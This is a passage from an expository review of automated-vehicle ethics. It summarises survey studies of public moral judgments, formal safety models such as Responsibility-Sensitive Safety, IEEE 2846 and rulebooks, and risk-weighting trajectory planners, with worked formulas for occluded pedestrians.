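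All three components affected the ratings. Lawful driving (the deed) raised the rating by 2.7 points, good character (the agent) by about 2.1, and a good outcome (the consequence) by 1.1. The figure for character is inferred from the reported test statistics. As a share of the variance in ratings (ω²), the effects were 0.098 for the deed, 0.051 for the agent and 0.038 for the consequence. By the usual conventions, the first is a medium effect and the other two are small.

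However, the model explained about half of the variance in ratings of the intersection story but only about 8 per cent for the cat story, which was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the intersection story alone, where ω² was 0.15 for the agent, 0.12 for the deed and 0.04 for the consequence. Because the model fitted only one of the two stories, it needs to be tested on more before anyone relies on it.

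The components also affected each other. At the intersection, the caring parent gained 3.2 points by stopping at the light, while the abusive parent gained only 1.8. Avoiding the accident added 2.1 points for the caring parent and 0.8 for the abusive one. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that software give each component a number from 0 to 1 and a relative weight, but a plain weighted sum would not reproduce these philosophers' judgments, because it gives the same credit for an act whoever performs it.

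The participants' moral theories made no detectable difference. But the data are too thin to support Dubljević's claims in the press release that utilitarians (who judge acts by their results), deontologists (who judge them by duties and rules) and virtue ethicists (who look to character) "all reached the same conclusions", and that the findings can be generalised. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, fewer than five for each version of a story, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The grouping is also doubtful, because those classed as virtue ethicists agreed more strongly than the deontologists with statements about rules and duties, and more strongly than the utilitarians with statements about happiness and suffering.

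Another problem is that the participants knew how each trip ended. Two parents who accelerate at the same light take the same risk, even if only one of them has an accident. People tend to judge the unlucky one more harshly, which philosophers call moral luck. A planner has to choose before the outcome occurs, so Pflanzer and colleagues say future studies should ask about expected consequences. The stories also had human drivers. A robotaxi has no caring or abusive character, although the purpose of its trip might play a similar part, for example when it is rushing an injured passenger to hospital.

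### Rating attributes

Gros and colleagues asked people directly which considerations an automated vehicle should take into account. They began with a list drawn partly from medical ethics, where doctors also weigh harm, cost and fairness. They then showed schematic drawings of traffic scenes to 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus.

Each topic had a critical version, in which serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one. In one critical scene, an empty vehicle with defective brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. In one non-critical scene, the vehicle drives down a narrow street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one in a wheelchair, and must choose its position on the road. Participants rated the relevance of every attribute from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), explained their answers and could add attributes of their own.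 The table gives the mean ratings.

| Attribute | Critical scenes | Non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm, including to family and friends | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Pedestrian's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (everyone's claim to a certain number of years) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
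| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues identify four significant changes: physical and psychological harm mattered more in critical scenes, while the law and the condition of the car mattered more in everyday ones. They infer that a vehicle may need different weights for different levels of danger. This would be hard to build, because a scene can change from everyday to critical in a second. For example, a vehicle passing a parked car outside a school sets its speed while the scene still looks routine, and the critical weights would apply only after a child had stepped out.

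Social utility, meaning a person's supposed value to society, came last in both columns, whereas social status had ranked fifth in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that their students may have been more progressive, that Europeans may differ from North Americans, and that people choosing between two deaths pick whatever seems least bad. The last explanation is the most useful for interpreting both studies, because someone who thinks a vehicle should ignore social status may still choose to save the executive if the website requires an answer.

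A relevance rating is not yet a weight. Gros and colleagues want to score each possible state of the world $x$ with a function of the form

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(A_i(x))$$

where $A_i$ is an attribute, $u_i$ converts it into a value and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, an engineer has to know how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. A mean of 3.91 for physical harm and 2.37 for arrival time gives an order of importance but no rate of exchange. Participants had a reason to avoid the bottom of the scale for arrival time, since the later study's definition warns that a car for which it is never relevant will never move. The creeping vehicle in the argument about harm avoidance is what a designer would get by taking a very low rating literally.

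The list also leaves out most of what changes the probability of a collision, such as a blocked view, a fast approach or a child running about. Participants split almost evenly on whether the attributes fully described the vehicle's decision. The most common complaint was that the surroundings were missing, such as whether the car was in a city or on an empty country road. Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency and, in response to this complaint, environmental harm, which covers damage to property, animals and nature. But the surroundings also affect how likely someone is to step into the road, and environmental harm does not capture that.

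### The same scenes as drawings and animations

Ratings meant to guide a vehicle should not depend much on how a researcher illustrates the scene. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of 103 people who saw black-and-white drawings with those of 101 people who saw 3D colour animations of the same scenes. The drawings group seems to be largely the sample from the first study.

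Using animations instead of drawings reversed one result, in the non-critical scene about damage to the car. People who saw the drawing rated preserving the car at 3.81 and physical damage to people at 2.66, so an engineer who set priorities from those ratings would have protected the car first. People who saw the animation rated physical damage to people higher, at 3.38 against 3.11 for preserving the car.

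Other changes were smaller. In critical scenes, the rating for a pedestrian's own responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55, and vulnerability also seemed more relevant. Gros and colleagues interpret the pattern as more utilitarian, because people who saw the animations placed more importance on reducing harm. But ratings for social status also rose, and ratings for fair innings did not, although the researchers had expected them to.

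Moving pictures may simply make a scene feel more dangerous. Participants correctly called non-critical scenes non-critical in half of their judgments of animations, compared with 60 per cent for drawings. The two groups also took part about a year apart and were not randomly assigned. One of the clearest results is that 75 per cent of judgments called the animated scenes relevant to automated driving, against 62 per cent for the drawings. But the test behind it assumes that all 4,285 evaluations were independent, although they came from only 204 people, so the difference is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

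### The same act by a person and by a machine

People may also judge a vehicle differently from a human driver who does the same thing. Earlier research was mixed. Malle and colleagues found that people considered it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, while Young and Monroe found that people blamed autonomous vehicles more harshly than human drivers.

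*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) reports two experiments in which participants saw sketches of crashes where the vehicle could neither brake nor swerve out of danger. The vehicle either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Some participants read that a human was driving, and others read that the vehicle drove itself. They rated each action from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable").

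In the first experiment, 360 participants rated the human driver's actions 3.64 on average and the autonomous vehicle's 3.18. The gap appeared whether the action killed the person inside the vehicle or the pedestrians. Both kinds of driver got better ratings for saving more lives. The first experiment also showed weak signs that people especially admired a human who sacrificed their own life, but these disappeared in the second experiment, which had 755 participants.

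The second experiment added a vehicle whose driving system was named "Alina". It acted identically to the nameless vehicle, yet its average rating was 3.11 instead of 2.86. The human driver scored 3.39, so the name closed nearly half the gap between the nameless vehicle and the human. This is a reason to be cautious about using approval to measure good driving, since a company could raise approval without making anyone safer. The ratings also suggest that a robotaxi that drove exactly like a good human driver might still be judged more harshly after a crash. It is unclear whether the same double standard applies to passing a school slowly, because these scenes all ended in death.

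Participants in the second experiment preferred saving one pedestrian to saving one occupant. This preference fits the idea that a person who gets into a driverless car has accepted some risk, although the participants may have had other reasons.

### What people expect of careful and competent driving

British law measures automated vehicles against a "careful and competent" human driver. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers asked 84 people in six workshops what that phrase should mean. They held the workshops in Leicester, in Stirling and for villagers around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants could question an expert, sort scenario cards and look at casualty figures before giving their views.

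Participants described good driving more in terms of behaviour than statistics. In their view, a careful and competent driver anticipates hazards, leaves space, adjusts speed to the conditions and considers other road users. An incident-free journey was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted cars to keep away from the pavement. Rural drivers mentioned horses, farm machinery, blind bends and the hand signals used on narrow lanes. Someone listing relevant features from a city office might miss some of these.

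Some of the expectations conflict. Rural drivers wanted an automated vehicle to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre requires it, and worried that too much caution would frustrate other drivers. Rural non-drivers wanted it to keep very closely to the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. They allowed an exception for avoiding an accident, but did not want the vehicle to overreact to birds. Participants in several groups asked for common sense or intuition, which are hard to test for.

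Most of the drivers thought that most human drivers today were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester non-driver group did. Pedestrians see the same streets from a more exposed position, so a benchmark based only on drivers' opinions could set the standard too low for them.

The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from about 38 per cent before the workshops to about 73 per cent afterwards. The rise accompanied an explanation that the phrase meant a standard well above the average driver, which many participants had not understood at first. According to the Department for Transport report, the sample does not represent the country, so the results are better evidence of the range of views, and of how explanation changes them, than of how many people hold each view.

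### What public judgments can settle

Studies like these are good at finding features that might be morally relevant. They can reveal considerations that engineers overlooked, such as psychological harm to a victim's family, and show a company that people will find some lawful behaviour unacceptable. A small workshop may be more useful for this than millions of online responses, because participants can explain what they mean and name features that the organisers left out.

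Experiments and surveys cannot show that a popular preference is justified. If most people in a country would spare an executive before a homeless person, that fact describes their attitudes but does not refute the codes that forbid using such characteristics. The double standard for machines raises a similar doubt, since a death is the same harm to the victim whether a human or a machine was driving.

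Stated judgments are also an uncertain guide to how people drive. Pflanzer and colleagues note that observers tend to blame a driver's ability where the driver would blame a difficult situation. They also cite research in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than in written stories. A philosopher who condemns accelerating at a yellow light may still do it. One driver in the Stirling workshop said that everyone in the room drove differently and believed they were competent. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest testing their model in a driving simulator, which would record what people do, although it would still pose no real danger to anyone.

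Researchers who want public values to guide design can accept most of this. Gros and colleagues present their method as a description of what people value, and say that legislators should decide whether to use or exclude an attribute. Public ratings would be one input, which society could revise as its values change. Gros and colleagues also argue that explicit values make it possible to explain a vehicle's choices, and that people will not trust a vehicle whose choices seem arbitrary. There is also a practical argument for their approach, since an engineer will set the penalty for delay by guessing if nobody asks the public.

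This is a good reason to consult people, especially those who bear the risk without having chosen it, but it does not establish when legislators should overrule them. A legislator who excludes social status but keeps vulnerability needs a moral argument for treating the two differently, not just a higher average rating. Who takes part also matters. The studies by Gros and colleagues relied mostly on students, and Pflanzer and colleagues surveyed only philosophers. Children could not take part in most of this research, so somebody else has to speak for them on the school street.

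## Specifying behaviour by rules and priorities

Participants in the British workshops wanted automated vehicles to anticipate hazards and adjust their speed to the conditions. Few people would disagree, but an engineer cannot test a vehicle against a rule such as "take care where someone may be hidden" until somebody has set a maximum speed for those situations.

### A speed limit for blocked views

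One possible requirement is that the vehicle can always stop before the nearest point where a hidden person could step out. If that point is a distance $d$ ahead, the formula already used for the creeping vehicle gives the greatest permitted speed, which is the positive root of $vt + v^2/2a = d$:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a little gentler than the earlier figure to allow for a damp road, the vehicle may travel at about 30 km/h when $d$ is 10 metres and 19 km/h when it is 5 metres. A tester can check this with a measured distance and the vehicle's speed log.

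A cruder rule fixes the speed in advance. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based "expert" driver for scenes in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. The expert slows to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) before its front bumper reaches the obstruction and holds that speed. Half a second after the pedestrian becomes visible, it brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it can stop within 3 metres of the point where the pedestrian came into view. Each scene has a paired control, and the expert drives both identically until the pedestrian appears, so it slows for the obstruction without needing any sign of a person.

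### Who might be behind the car

Taken literally, the stopping formula stops the vehicle beside every parked car, because $d$ shrinks to zero as the vehicle approaches. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, use the same formula but drop the limit once the vehicle's front would pass before anyone could step in front of it. Someone could still run into the vehicle's side, but that can happen even when the vehicle is stationary.

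Suppose a hidden person needs a time $T$ to cross the gap between the parked car and the vehicle's path. For a vehicle passing at constant speed, the worst case is a person who would reach the path just as the front bumper does. The vehicle is then $vT$ away when the person appears, so it can stop in time only if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vT, \quad \text{or} \quad v \le 2a(T - t)$$

The table applies this to a gap of two metres, with the same reaction time and braking as before.

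| Assumption about the hidden person | Time to cross the gap | Highest passing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | – | The posted limit |
| Walks out at 1.6 m/s | 1.25 s | 32 km/h |
| Runs out at 2.8 m/s | 0.71 s | 9 km/h |
| Runs out at 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | None |

In the last row, the person reaches the vehicle's path before the brakes come on, so slowing down can only make the impact less severe. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, a designer who assumes a walking child need not slow the vehicle at all, while one who assumes a running child must slow it to less than a third of the limit. The physics is the same in both cases, but choosing which row to use is a moral decision, which is easy to miss because the choice looks like a technical parameter.

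The designer could also use different rows at different times, such as the running-child row from three o'clock until half past three and the walking-child row for the rest of the day. This rule is just as easy to test, but the designer accepts the risk to a child who runs out at eleven in the morning. Graubohm and colleagues point out that German law lets drivers trust pedestrians to behave sensibly only if they are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment, and a vehicle cannot determine whether a person it hasn't detected is an adult.

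Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forced the vehicle to pass three large recreational vehicles with a gap of only 32.5 centimetres. Their moderate assumptions were a hidden pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². The trip took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden people, 29.1 seconds with the moderate assumptions, and 76 seconds with extreme ones that combined sprinting pedestrians, slow reactions and black ice. Even under the moderate assumptions, the vehicle braked uncomfortably to below walking pace at each obstruction and could still have hit a running child.

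Graubohm and colleagues conclude that a speed limit alone does not solve the problem. Cities could remove parking beside the lane, or the public could accept that some collisions will remain. The researchers argue that developers should not make that decision alone.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to write down reasonable assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to hurt others. RSS has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you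 can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear vehicle at speed $v_r$ and the vehicle in front at speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking considered reasonable. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is about 23 metres. It would be 35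 metres if the formula assumed that the front car could stop instantly.

Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear vehicle must make a "proper response", which here means braking after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front vehicle brakes no harder than assumed. They extend the proof to other situations and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for distances along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

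Proof is attractive because road testing takes so long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again. A proof about the rules remains valid when the software changes, although engineers must still show that the new software follows the rules.

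### Hidden pedestrians and blame

When a vehicle's view is blocked, RSS starts from the worst case, in which any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any speed, and then excludes situations it classes as unreasonable. Using the example of a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. On the school street, this assumption excludes the event that the parents fear most.

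The assumption also affects blame. In RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response. If a child runs out too late for a vehicle to stop, but the vehicle brakes as required, it has made the proper response and may not be responsible under RSS, even though the collision was foreseeable.

Mobileye's later guide, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, appears stricter. Graubohm and colleagues report that under this guide, a vehicle that hits a previously hidden pedestrian is free of responsibility only if it stopped accelerating as soon as the pedestrian could be detected and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. They calculate that the vehicle may therefore have to drive below 10 km/h near a blocked view, before anyone has appeared. Yet the guide describes planning for the fastest possible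 pedestrian as "too defensive", because it would mean driving slower than 1 m/s even five metres from the parked cars. Graubohm and colleagues find the texts contradictory.

Mobileye's *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety* defends RSS by saying that its fourth rule, on limited visibility, covers pedestrians who appear from between parked cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that human drivers also rely on reasonable assumptions, and that driving would be impossible without them. They want regulators to set the values used in these assumptions. These are good reasons for making some assumptions, but they do not justify assuming that children stay on the pavement.

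*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response. For instance, a car might move over to make room for a falling cyclist and be hit by another car. If moving over broke its proper response, the first car would be responsible for the collision under RSS, even though moving over may have saved the cyclist's life.

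Engineers continue to build on RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to vehicles that hand some driving functions to computers elsewhere. In its example at 50 km/h, an extra 0.2 seconds of response time would lengthen the safe distance by about 4.5 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test scenes, but reduces its safe distances to the physical limit. The original distances are deliberately cautious, which is useful on the road but hinders testers looking for scenes that a better driver could have survived.

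### A standard for assumptions

Two companies could use different rows of the table and both claim that their assumptions are reasonable. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineering organisation IEEE, addresses this problem by requiring developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may behave. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

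For each scenario and type of road user, the standard lists which quantities need a limit. When a pedestrian crosses the vehicle's path, for example, these include the pedestrian's speed, rate of turning and response time. The standard gives the limits only as symbols, such as $v_{\max}$, so a developer has to choose the numbers, and published values vary widely. IEEE's overview cites average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker, and a running maximum of 12.4 m/s. In the example of the two-metre gap, the vehicle doesn't need to slow at all if the developer chooses the lowest of these speeds, but no speed is safe if the developer chooses the highest.

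A credible rate of occurrence is also a matter of judgment, because the definition sets no rate below which a developer may ignore an event. A child running out from behind a parked car is surely foreseeable near a school by this definition. Of the seven scenarios in the overview, the one about hidden road users is set at an intersection, so a developer would have to adapt it to a car parked halfway along a street. IEEE intends the scenarios as building blocks and does not claim that the list is complete.

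IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives guidance on choosing values for these assumptions, updating them as a scene unfolds and validating the choice. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. According to IEEE's working group on ADS behavioural safety, perception and prediction errors remain outside the standard's scope, and the standard does not guarantee a system's overall safety. A developer could therefore make sound assumptions about children hidden from view and still sell a vehicle that fails to detect that its view is blocked.

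### Ranking rules with a rulebook

RSS and IEEE 2846 mostly concern collisions, but a vehicle also has to stay in its lane, leave room for cyclists and reach its destination. These aims can conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, to handle such conflicts.

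In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a harm rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The scores show how badly a rule is broken because Censi and colleagues expect vehicles to break rules sometimes, and want them to do so as little as possible.

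The rulebook then ranks the rules. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. When the ranking is complete, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better. A designer may leave some rules unranked, and the developers of each vehicle can then rank those themselves.

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Passing within the lane would leave 0.9 metres between them, but the rulebook, whose rules are ordered from most to least important, requires 1.5. These figures are invented.

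| Rule | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave 1.5 m beside a cyclist | 0.6 m short | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay stuck for over 20 s | 0 | 0 | 25 s over |
| Keep within the solid line | 0 | 0.6 m over | 0 |

The second rule eliminates squeezing past and the third eliminates waiting, so the vehicle crosses the line. If a lorry is coming the other way, crossing the line would break the collision rule, so the vehicle waits.

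The order of the middle rules matters. If "do not stay stuck" ranked above clearance, the lorry's arrival would make the vehicle squeeze past the cyclist. Censi and colleagues use that order in an experiment where the vehicle overtakes a stationary vehicle. It is sensible there because a close pass can at worst scrape the vehicles, but it would be dangerous with a cyclist. In the same experiment, they also swapped clearance and lane keeping. The vehicle crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping did.

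In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision is unavoidable. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down. If collisions that would be the vehicle's own fault rank above those caused by others, it stays in its lane and hits the oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS. The people in the vehicles have reason to prefer the slower crash, though a company worried about lawsuits might prefer the second ranking.

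Censi and colleagues say that national or global regulation, developed after public discussion, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, instead of leaving them to engineers. Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Changing priorities and uncertain outcomes

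Later work makes rankings easier to adapt. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, groups rules so that a designer can reorder whole groups at once. For an ambulance on duty, progress might outrank road rules, which would let it temporarily drive against traffic. *ScenicRules* also includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups until the ranking agrees as closely as possible with people's preferences between recorded trajectories. This could reveal a ranking that nobody would defend. But if impatient drivers judge the trajectories, the algorithm could rank progress above a cyclist's safety.

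Context can justify breaking an ordinary rule. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that vehicles should match the speed of surrounding traffic when rigidly following the posted limit would increase risk. That may be right on a motorway, but outside a school where everyone speeds, the exception would remove a protection that children need.

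*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a planner that considers only the next few moments can obey every rule until a violation becomes unavoidable. It proposes predicting further ahead and temporarily relaxing a lower-priority rule when rules conflict. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) applies rulebooks to model predictive control, which repeatedly recalculates the best plan for the next short stretch of driving.

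Rulebooks originally compared outcomes as if the planner knew what each one would be, but a planner passing a parked car does not know whether a child is behind it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the method to decisions that involve risk. Strict ranking is awkward in these cases. If expected harm to people comes first, every reduction in speed lowers it slightly and no amount of delay can outweigh that reduction, so the vehicle again ends up creeping. A designer can treat risks below some threshold as zero, or give up strict ranking and weigh risk against delay numerically, but both options require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

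### Caution without stopping traffic

Supporters of explicit rules have a partial answer to the charge of overcaution. A vehicle can follow a plan that expects a clear road, rather than crawl past everything, as long as it keeps a safe alternative available.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this to blocked views such as the crest of a hill. The planner assumes that visible vehicles will keep their speed, but also checks that its own vehicle could still stop if it braked fully after one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds. In simulation, the vehicle slowed down early enough that a separate safety filter did not have to intervene.

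In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the vehicle plans two trajectories that begin the same way, one to make progress and one as a fallback. At a simulated intersection, a planner that ignored the blocked view collided with another vehicle, and existing cautious methods braked more than necessary. The new planner crossed safely, accelerating to 5.23 m/s (about 19 km/h) as it received more information.

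Such planners reduce delay when the view improves during the approach. They help less on the street with the recreational vehicles, where the autonomous vehicle cannot detect a child until it is almost level with the gap. If the child can reach the autonomous vehicle's path before the brakes come on, no alternative plan will be quick enough. The remaining options are a wider gap, a lower speed to soften the impact, or no parking.

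### Features that nobody listed

Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a neural network trained on human driving. A parent, a regulator or a rival engineer can read the assumption that no child will run out, object to it, and test a vehicle with a different value. This matters because an assumption about pedestrian speed can greatly change the result. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, so that a reviewer can also work out what the rules imply together. It notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts, which logic cannot settle.

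Inspecting the rules is less effective at revealing what they omit. Whether or not morality can be codified in principle, any actual rulebook is finite. The grandfather who has fallen near the school gate is outside the vehicle's path. If the rules cover only collisions, clearance, lane keeping and delay, a vehicle that drives past him gets a perfect score.

A designer could add a rule about people in distress. Censi and colleagues provide an operation for adding rules, but it is certain to preserve the existing order only if the new rule goes at the bottom. If the rules form a complete ranking, the new rule then matters only when two options tie on everything above it, including arrival time. The vehicle might call for help if doing so doesn't affect the passenger, but it would not stop for even a few seconds. To make it stop, the designer has to rank helping the grandfather above avoiding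 a delay for the passenger, and then recheck the decisions that depended on the old order.

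## Simulation studies of planners that weigh risk to each person

A planner that follows a strict ranking of rules cannot weigh a tiny chance of injury against a long delay. Some researchers have therefore built planners that estimate the risk to each person on each possible path and combine the estimates into a score. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one from the Technical University of Munich that they tested in simulation. They worry that manufacturers will program cars to protect passengers first, because passengers have an incentive to choose such cars, and that pedestrians and cyclists will bear the extra risk.

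### Estimating the risk to each person

At every time step, the planner goes through four stages:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It scores the trajectories in the best level that contains any.
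4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest score until the next time step.

The software generates the candidates by varying the speed and lateral position that the vehicle should reach two seconds later. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) reports that longer horizons took more computing time without significantly improving the planning. With the half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² used earlier, a car needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 30 km/h but 2.5 seconds from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed no candidate extends to a complete stop.

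A neural network predicts where each road user will be, in steps of a tenth of a second. For each step it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped probability distribution $f_i$ around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that falls inside the rectangle the vehicle would occupy:

$$p_i \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f_i(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

The risk values account for uncertainty about where detected people will go, but not for the possibility that the sensors have missed someone. A child hidden behind a double-parked car gets no risk value and so doesn't affect the score of any path. The planner would need a separate rule to slow down when its view is blocked.

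Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. Suppose road users $A$ and $B$, with masses $m$ and speeds $v$, collide at an angle $\alpha$. Their relative speed $u$ and the change in $A$'s speed are given by

$$u^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2, \qquad \Delta v_A = u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. A logistic curve converts this into harm:

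$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

$H$ is the estimated probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people. The last coefficient depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

The risk to a person is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along the trajectory. Adding the values from every moment would count the same collision many times, since a pedestrian who is in the way at one moment is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

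### Scoring the paths

If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk but staying behind would not, the planner discards the overtaking trajectory, however much time it would save. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner minimises risk and ignores comfort and travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit, but they point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, for example through speed limits.

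Among valid trajectories, the score adds costs for risk, discomfort and lost time. The risk cost combines several ethical principles. For $n$ road users with risks $R_i$ and possible harms $H_i$, three of its terms are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, and minimising it minimises total risk. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks, so it penalises inequality. $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues link this term to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks the term, because harms that are not multiplied by their probabilities would otherwise be much larger than the risks.

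Geisslinger uses simple cases to argue that no single principle is enough. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50 per cent chance of the greatest harm (1.0) rather than give two people each a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner that considered only equality would choose certain maximum harm for two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm for only one of them.

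A fourth term reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger. Each person has a responsibility value $r_i$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It rises if a collision would happen outside the area that the person could legally reach, for instance because a cyclist has ignored a right of way. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small value because heavy, fast vehicles bring more risk into traffic. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars in the knowledge that they will stop. The full risk cost in the dissertation is

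$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i$$

Geisslinger recognises that the minus sign is dangerous, because a large enough deduction would reward the vehicle for endangering the person at fault. In this version, each person's contribution to the combined total-risk and responsibility terms is $w_B(1-r_i)R_i/n$, which can never be negative. The 2022 text does not divide the deduction by $n$, so with four road users and a responsibility of 0.5 for a jaywalker, the combined terms would improve when the jaywalker's risk rises.

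### A pedestrian, an oncoming driver and the occupant

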